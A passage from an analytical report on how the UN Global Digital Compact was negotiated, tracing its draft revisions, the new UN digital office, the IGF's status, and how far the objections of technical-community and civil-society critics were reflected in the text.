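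One of two proposals that contributed to the concern was for a new office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate work on digital technology. The zero draft provided for "a liaison presence in Geneva", which implied that the main office would be elsewhere. Rev.1 dropped the Geneva presence and said the office would absorb the staff and resources of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Rev.2 went furthest, committing governments to establish an office that would also be a "focal point for states and stakeholders" and help with follow-up to the Compact. In Rev.3 the co-facilitators limited the office's role to coordination within the UN and required the Secretary-General only to submit a proposal, after consulting governments. The adopted text kept these limits.

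The General Assembly approved the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in December 2024. According to the Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic research group, the office began work in New York the following month under Amandeep Singh Gill, previously the technology envoy. Gill's position also gives him a seat on the IGF's Leadership Panel, which links the two institutions. The Internet Governance Project also reports that agencies in Geneva and Paris feared losing control of digital issues to New York, and that the new office regarded WSIS as competition. It attributes the second claim to unnamed observers and acknowledges that the office doesn't say so openly.

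The other proposal was a high-level review of the Compact. The zero draft planned one every two years, starting in the Assembly's 80th session, each ending in a "Progress Declaration" that governments would negotiate beforehand. In one respect this was more intergovernmental than the abandoned forum, which would have involved no negotiation. Rev.1 reduced the series to a single meeting in the 81st session and dropped the declaration. Rev.2 moved the meeting to the 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and it stayed there. The adopted text provides for "meaningful participation of all stakeholders" and names the IGF among the contributors, but governments will decide the format. The Internet Society had wanted both the review and the office deleted, with existing bodies doing the work.

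### "Status quo" and "status quo plus"

On 28 August, Kleinwächter commented on Rev.4 in a discussion that Alexander (2024) had opened on the ICANN mailing list. He saw "status quo" for the IGF in Geneva and "status quo plus" for the Compact in New York, and wrote that the "imbalance is growing". He thought it was bad that governments would control the 2027 meeting, and was unsure whether WSIS would absorb the follow-up to the Compact or vice versa.

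Others in the thread were less pessimistic. Alexander agreed that the draft kept the 2005 position on internet governance and regretted that it did nothing for the IGF's finances, but found the follow-up "a bit more grounded in existing mechanisms". Chris Buckridge had mixed feelings about losing the annual track, but on balance saw the change as a positive acknowledgement of the work already under way within WSIS. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society thought postponing the difficult questions was the best available compromise and that the text "should be good enough".

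The drafts support one of Kleinwächter's points, that the office and the review were new and the IGF gained nothing comparable. But his account leaves out how much both had shrunk since the spring. A series of reviews had become one meeting, the office had lost its role in follow-up, and annual progress reports had become a single report. Governments had also tied the Compact more closely to Geneva's calendar by having the Secretary-General map who was doing what under the Compact and include the results in the UN's report on WSIS before the 2025 review. New York still gained more than Geneva, but less than it would have under the zero draft.

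Kleinwächter later reported in CircleID's *IGF 2024 in Riyadh* that many participants at the December 2024 meeting considered renewal of the IGF's mandate a largely technical matter, now that the Compact had recognised the IGF as the primary platform. He also wrote that the technology envoy's office had created new opportunities to strengthen the IGF.

### A forum for the internet, but not for AI?

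The Compact gives the IGF no specific part in AI governance. It calls the IGF "primary" only for "Internet governance issues", and no draft mentions the IGF in its section on AI. Rev.2 instead named the ITU's AI for Good Summit as a possible setting for the Global Dialogue. From Rev.3 onwards, the Dialogue was to meet alongside "existing relevant" UN conferences, which could include the IGF, but governments later chose the AI for Good Summit for the first session.

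No draft proposed the IGF as host of the AI talks. The IGF community came close to asking for something similar in its 2023 letter, which Alexander summarises as a call for any follow-up to the Compact to take place in the IGF environment. That would have included the commitments on AI. The annual track in Rev.1 and Rev.2 would also have included them, because it was to cover all of the Compact's commitments, so the IGF lost more on AI than on the internet when the track was removed.

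People still discussed AI at the Internet Governance Forum. Kleinwächter counted more than 30 sessions on the subject in Riyadh, where UN officials presented their plans for the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. He warned that the growing number of venues could leave out developing countries, many of which lack the staff to follow them all. Guterres had made a similar complaint about fragmentation to justify the Digital Cooperation Forum.

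### What the WSIS+20 review decided

Governments created the IGF with a five-year mandate, then extended it by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted the WSIS+20 outcome, which made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. This removed the most direct threat to the IGF, which was that a government could bargain over its existence whenever the mandate came up for renewal.

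The IGF's funding remained less certain. Kleinwächter had blamed the forum's weaknesses largely on its poor budget, and complained that the biggest internet companies contributed very little. The outcome calls for the IGF to have a stable basis with appropriate staff and resources, which goes further than the Compact's "voluntary funding". But governments did not decide how to pay for this, and asked the Secretary-General for proposals.

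Governments also had to decide how WSIS and the Compact would fit together. Six months earlier, the Internet Governance Project had described two possible mergers: either the Compact would absorb the WSIS forums, or those forums would take on the Compact's goals. It thought it more likely that both would continue in parallel with little integration. Governments chose coordination over a merger and asked the UN's inter-agency group on the information society for a joint roadmap to implement the two agreements. The Compact's own review is still due in New York in the session that opens in September 2027.

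## What did the technical community and civil society object to, and were they heard?

Critics outside government objected to both the Compact's content and the way governments were writing it. Their first big dispute with the UN was over content and began nine months before there was a draft. On 19 June 2023, Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, told a European conference on internet governance that preparations for the proposed Digital Cooperation Forum would be "tripartite", involving governments, the private sector and civil society. He counted the technical community as part of civil society.

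Two months later Sally Costerton of ICANN, Paul Wilson of APNIC and John Curran of ARIN replied in *A Top-Down Attempt to Minimize the Role of the Technical Community*. APNIC and ARIN are the registries that hand out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region and North America. The three executives argued that the people who keep the internet running have a different job from civil society, and that the WSIS agreements recognised this.

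The 2005 Tunis text gives only weak support to the technical community's claim to be a separate stakeholder group. It recognises the community's contribution "within those stakeholder groups" it has just listed, such as governments, companies and civil society. This places engineers across those groups, whereas Gill placed them all in civil society. The ten-year review of 2015 supports the claim better, because in it governments listed the technical and academic communities alongside civil society.

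The same objection appears in the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC AN Proactive Advice UN Global Digital Compact Process* (2023). Not all of the technical community signed on. Crépin-Leblond (2023), on the *ICANN Blog*, reported that people were already asking why the other address registries and the Internet Society had not signed. Even so, the objectors got what they wanted, as both the zero draft and the adopted text name the technical community separately from civil society.

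### The open letter

On 1 July 2024, five days after Rev.2 was released, 37 engineers and internet policy specialists addressed *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024) to Guterres and Gill. They included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's pioneers, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. Many others held or had held posts at the IETF or the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. All of them signed in a personal capacity, so a mailing-list message was wrong to describe the letter as "from IETF".

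The internet consists of separate networks that each join for their own reasons, so it has no centre of control. The signatories considered this an essential property and argued that placing a hierarchy over technical decisions would damage the internet. They accepted that governments had to deal with abuse online, but warned that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance", and that such language in the final text would harm economies and societies.

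The signatories did not identify the proposals. In Rev.2, the most likely candidates are the reference to "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches" to internet governance, the new UN office and the review meeting in New York. Another candidate, the zero draft's reference to maintaining the internet at the "governance, content and technical layers", had already been removed. It brought technical operations into a UN text, though only in a sentence supporting the IGF and multistakeholder cooperation.

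None of these passages would have given the UN authority over domain names, addresses or standards, so "mandate" is too strong a word for them. The more defensible worry is that governments that want more control could cite a phrase like "multilateral approaches" in later negotiations, and that a new office could gradually draw work away from other bodies.

### The registries' requests

A second group, the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, made more specific requests. It grew out of an informal alliance founded by the registries for British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand domain names, according to *Growing technical coalition raises concerns about UN Global Digital Compact process* (2024) by Nominet, the British registry.

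In its *Joint Statement at UN Stakeholder Consultation on GDC Zero Draft*, the coalition asked the co-facilitators to drop "universal" from the description of the desired internet and add "global, open, interoperable, and resilient". It wanted "multistakeholder Internet governance" instead of "multistakeholder cooperation", a phrase it considered unfamiliar. Global Partners Digital said in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) that "cooperation" could suggest a more restrictive approach. The coalition also wanted discussions about the internet's future to take place where all groups met "on equal footing", rather than in new intergovernmental bodies.

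By 21 May the coalition welcomed a "reduction of earlier proposed duplication of forums" in its *Statement to the GDC Rev1 Meeting* (2024), but on 7 August it complained of "limited meaningful reduction" in the new UN-led initiatives. This was harsh, because by then the co-facilitators had cut a series of reviews to one meeting and dropped the AI fund. However, the new office, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were still in the text.

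### Two minutes each

The complaints about process were better founded. Stakeholders spoke to the co-facilitators in online sessions, and DNSRF describes the 22 August session as people reading two-minute statements one after another, with no real debate. The June session lasted 90 minutes, according to ICANN's *Webinars on the GDC First Revision* (2024). At two minutes each, at most 45 people could have spoken, with no time left for replies.

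The August session's timing also suited some participants better than others, since it began at 10 a.m. in New York, which was 11 p.m. in Tokyo and 2 a.m. the next day in Wellington. Two weeks earlier, the coalition, whose members included registries in Japan and New Zealand, had complained that the format and timing of recent consultations did not cater to global participation.

The previous open consultation was held on 21 June, when the coalition delivered its *Statement at second stakeholder consultation on Revision 1 of Global Digital Compact* (2024). DNSRF dates it to May, which would make the gap three months rather than two. Even so, the co-facilitators issued both Rev.2 and Rev.3 in those two months. Rev.2 replaced the draft under discussion only five days after the June session. CCIA (2024), a trade association of internet and telecommunications companies, told the session that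 it understood a new draft was imminent but that stakeholders had not been given it.

The co-facilitators circulated Rev.3 to governments only, under the silence procedure. Less than a day later, on 12 July, Jorge Cancio, writing from a Swiss government address, sent the draft to an ICANN mailing list in the thread *GDC Rev 3_silence procedure.pdf*. Samantha Dickinson, another subscriber, replied the same day with a comparison with Rev.2. Subscribers could therefore read the text but couldn't find out what governments disliked about it. After states broke silence, one official told the list only that it was fair to assume they had done so on "most issues of importance to us".

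In its August statement, signed by 19 organisations, the coalition pointed out that Rev.3 and the timetable were still unpublished and said it could not tell how earlier contributions had affected the drafts. In its *Statement at stakeholder consultation on Revision 3 of Global Digital Compact* (2024), at the 22 August session, it asked the co-facilitators to address both points. Six days later Rev.4 reached the public as an unofficial copy, as Rev.3 had.

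Neither Gill nor the co-facilitators appear to have answered the open letter in public. The closest thing to a defence came before the letter, in April, when Eneström told governments that the zero draft sought to "reflect and draw on" the contributions of states and stakeholders, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*. ICANN later blamed the General Assembly's rules more than the two ambassadors. In its *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process* (2024), Veni Markovski, ICANN's representative at the UN, wrote that the rules had severely limited the ambassadors' efforts to involve stakeholders, and that valuable feedback was lost because nobody made recordings, transcripts or notes. Many participants published their own statements, so some of the contributions survive, but outsiders can't trace how the drafters used them.

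### Human rights and internet shutdowns

Civil society groups shared many of these complaints and asked how they could endorse a text that only states had negotiated, but their main concern was human rights. More than 30 organisations, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Association for Progressive Communications, signed Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (19 July 2024). They wanted governments to refrain from mass surveillance, protect end-to-end encryption and refer consistently to international human rights law, where Rev.3 often had only "international law".

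They also regretted weaker support for a proposed advisory service at the UN human rights office. The zero draft had asked the Secretary-General for a proposal to establish one. In the adopted text, governments only "acknowledge" the office's efforts to provide such advice, within its existing mandate and with voluntary funding. The final wording on surveillance and encryption still calls only for compliance with international law.

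The clause on internet shutdowns changed the most. In the zero draft, governments promised to refrain from shutdowns and to ensure that any restrictions complied fully with international law, including the principles of "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination". A government that restricted access would have needed a legal basis and a real need, and could not have gone further than that need required or singled out particular groups.

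Global Partners Digital had asked in April for stronger wording that also covered partial disruptions. Rev.2 partly met this request by adding "measures that target Internet access" to what governments should avoid, and it kept the four principles. Rev.3 did not change the clause. DNSRF reported that in Rev.4 the co-facilitators replaced the principles with a requirement that restrictions accord with national legislation and comply with international law. National legislation is a poor safeguard because a government can pass a law to authorize its own restrictions.

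In September they deleted the passage on restrictions, leaving only a promise to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". Jordan Carter of the Australian registry said in Alexander's thread that this last change weakened the text. Whether the text is weaker than Rev.4 is debatable, since the remaining promise has no exception for national law. It is clearly weaker than the zero draft, because critics of a shutdown can no longer quote the four principles from the Compact. The human rights section does contain a general promise, absent from the zero draft, not to restrict the flow of information in ways "inconsistent with obligations under international law".

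Campaigners disagreed about whether the Compact's call to refrain from internet shutdowns was a success. Access Now (2024) agreed with the call but regretted that the clause set no consequences and did not mention human rights. After the Compact was adopted, 22 organisations and two individuals pointed out in ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future* that UN bodies had previously gone further and condemned shutdowns. Yet a participant interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* listed the position against shutdowns among civil society's successes, while complaining that it was unclear how submissions had been used.

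### "Misplaced and alarmist"

Part of civil society disagreed with the engineers. In mid-August the Global Digital Justice Forum, a group of organisations that speaks for movements in developing countries, answered the open letter. The Forum called the fear of a government takeover "misplaced and alarmist" and pointed out that Rev.3 committed governments to work with all the other groups.

More fundamentally, the Forum thought the inclusive, bottom-up model that the engineers praised was still an aspiration, because internet governance had never been fully representative and large technology companies had captured much of the digital economy. It argued that governments therefore had a duty to invest in public digital services and to connect people whom the market had left out. The Forum overstated their number as half the world; the Compact's figure is 2.6 billion people, or about a third.

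Nandini Chami of the Indian organisation IT for Change made the charge more sharply in the online magazine Bot Populi (2024), blaming "laissez-faire multistakeholderism" for letting these companies capture rule-making. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa was less enthusiastic about the remedy because she thought the Compact put resources for AI ahead of reducing more basic inequalities, but she valued it as a place to work on those inequalities.

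The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The engineers were defending the way people agree on protocols and web standards, and the dominance of a few platforms does not show that this method has failed. But they had also claimed that the wider model of internet governance "has served the world", and the Forum's criticism applies to that claim. The engineers were also responding to an earlier draft, Rev.2, which had a paragraph endorsing "multilateral" approaches. The co-facilitators had removed that word from that paragraph by the time the Forum replied.

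Bot Populi also reported that Cerf had backtracked by endorsing Rev.3 in a letter of 19 August. Cerf and Carol Roach wrote that letter to the co-facilitators on behalf of the Internet Governance Forum (2024). Its tone is warmer, and they found "much to support" in the draft, but they also named four paragraphs that could create "a parallel track of UN digital processes" outside WSIS. Their objection is close to the open letter's concern about centralisation, but refers to specific parts of the text.

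### Who can take the credit?

| What critics asked for | When | What they got | When the text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate standing for the technical community | 2023 | Yes | Zero draft |
| No Digital Cooperation Forum | 2023 | Yes | Zero draft |
| An "open", "global" and "interoperable" internet, not a "universal" one | April 2024 | Yes, but "free" also went | Rev.1 |
| Internet governance described as multistakeholder | April 2024 | Yes | Probably Rev.4 |
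| Equal footing for all groups | April 2024 | No | Never |
| Fewer new UN bodies | April 2024 | Smaller ones | Rev.1 to Rev.3 |
| Stronger wording on shutdowns | April 2024 | A broader promise without the legal test | Rev.2, Rev.4 and September |
| No weakening of the IGF's annual track | August 2024 | No | Rev.4 removed it |

On 15 July, ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) listed three gains: the absence of the Digital Cooperation Forum, the recognition of the technical community and the support for the IGF. All three were already in the zero draft, so neither the open letter nor the coalition can have caused them. The protests of 2023 could have, and Costerton, Wilson and Curran had wanted the technical community to be listed separately. But the Freedom Online Coalition's advisers had urged its member governments to do the same, and any of those governments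 could have raised the point.

The coalition's best evidence that it was heard is Rev.1. Three weeks after the April session, that draft replaced "universal, free and secure" with "open, global, interoperable and reliable", which includes three of the four adjectives the coalition had requested. Global Partners Digital had also objected to the old description, so the coalition can't claim sole credit for the change. In July, the civil society groups complained that "reliable" was an unfamiliar term that governments might misread, but it stayed in the text. They said Rev.3 had introduced the term, though it had been there since May.

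The open letter's only plausible success is the removal of "multilateral" eleven days later. But governments were discussing Rev.2 during those days, and on 1 July the European Union told them in its *EU Statement* (2024) that it "strongly supports" multistakeholder digital governance. Either the letter or these discussions could explain the change.

It is hard to separate the critics' influence from that of governments, partly because the critics worked through governments. Nominet says the coalition shared its positions with national negotiators, and ICANN held webinars that helped participants alert their own governments. A successful argument would then have reached the co-facilitators as a country's position. For the WSIS+20 review, Markovski advised going further and supplying experts to national delegations.

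Cerf and Roach asked the co-facilitators on 19 August not to weaken the IGF's annual track, but eight days later it had been removed from the text. Campaigners wanted a stronger clause on internet shutdowns, several governments wanted a weaker one, and the negotiators removed the clause's legal test.

### Little about AI

The engineers did not mention AI in their letter, and the coalition did not mention it in its April or August statements. The coalition's general objection to new intergovernmental bodies would have covered the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. But the coalition did not say who should sit in either, even though the co-facilitators changed the Dialogue's membership three times between April and July.

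In the July brief, civil society groups asked for stakeholders to help design new bodies, and for governments to stop using technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. They cited the UN human rights chief's call for a moratorium or ban on AI tools that cannot be used lawfully. Governments committed to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of new technologies, but not to stop using any of them. Stakeholders were consulted on the design of the AI bodies, but governments negotiated it.
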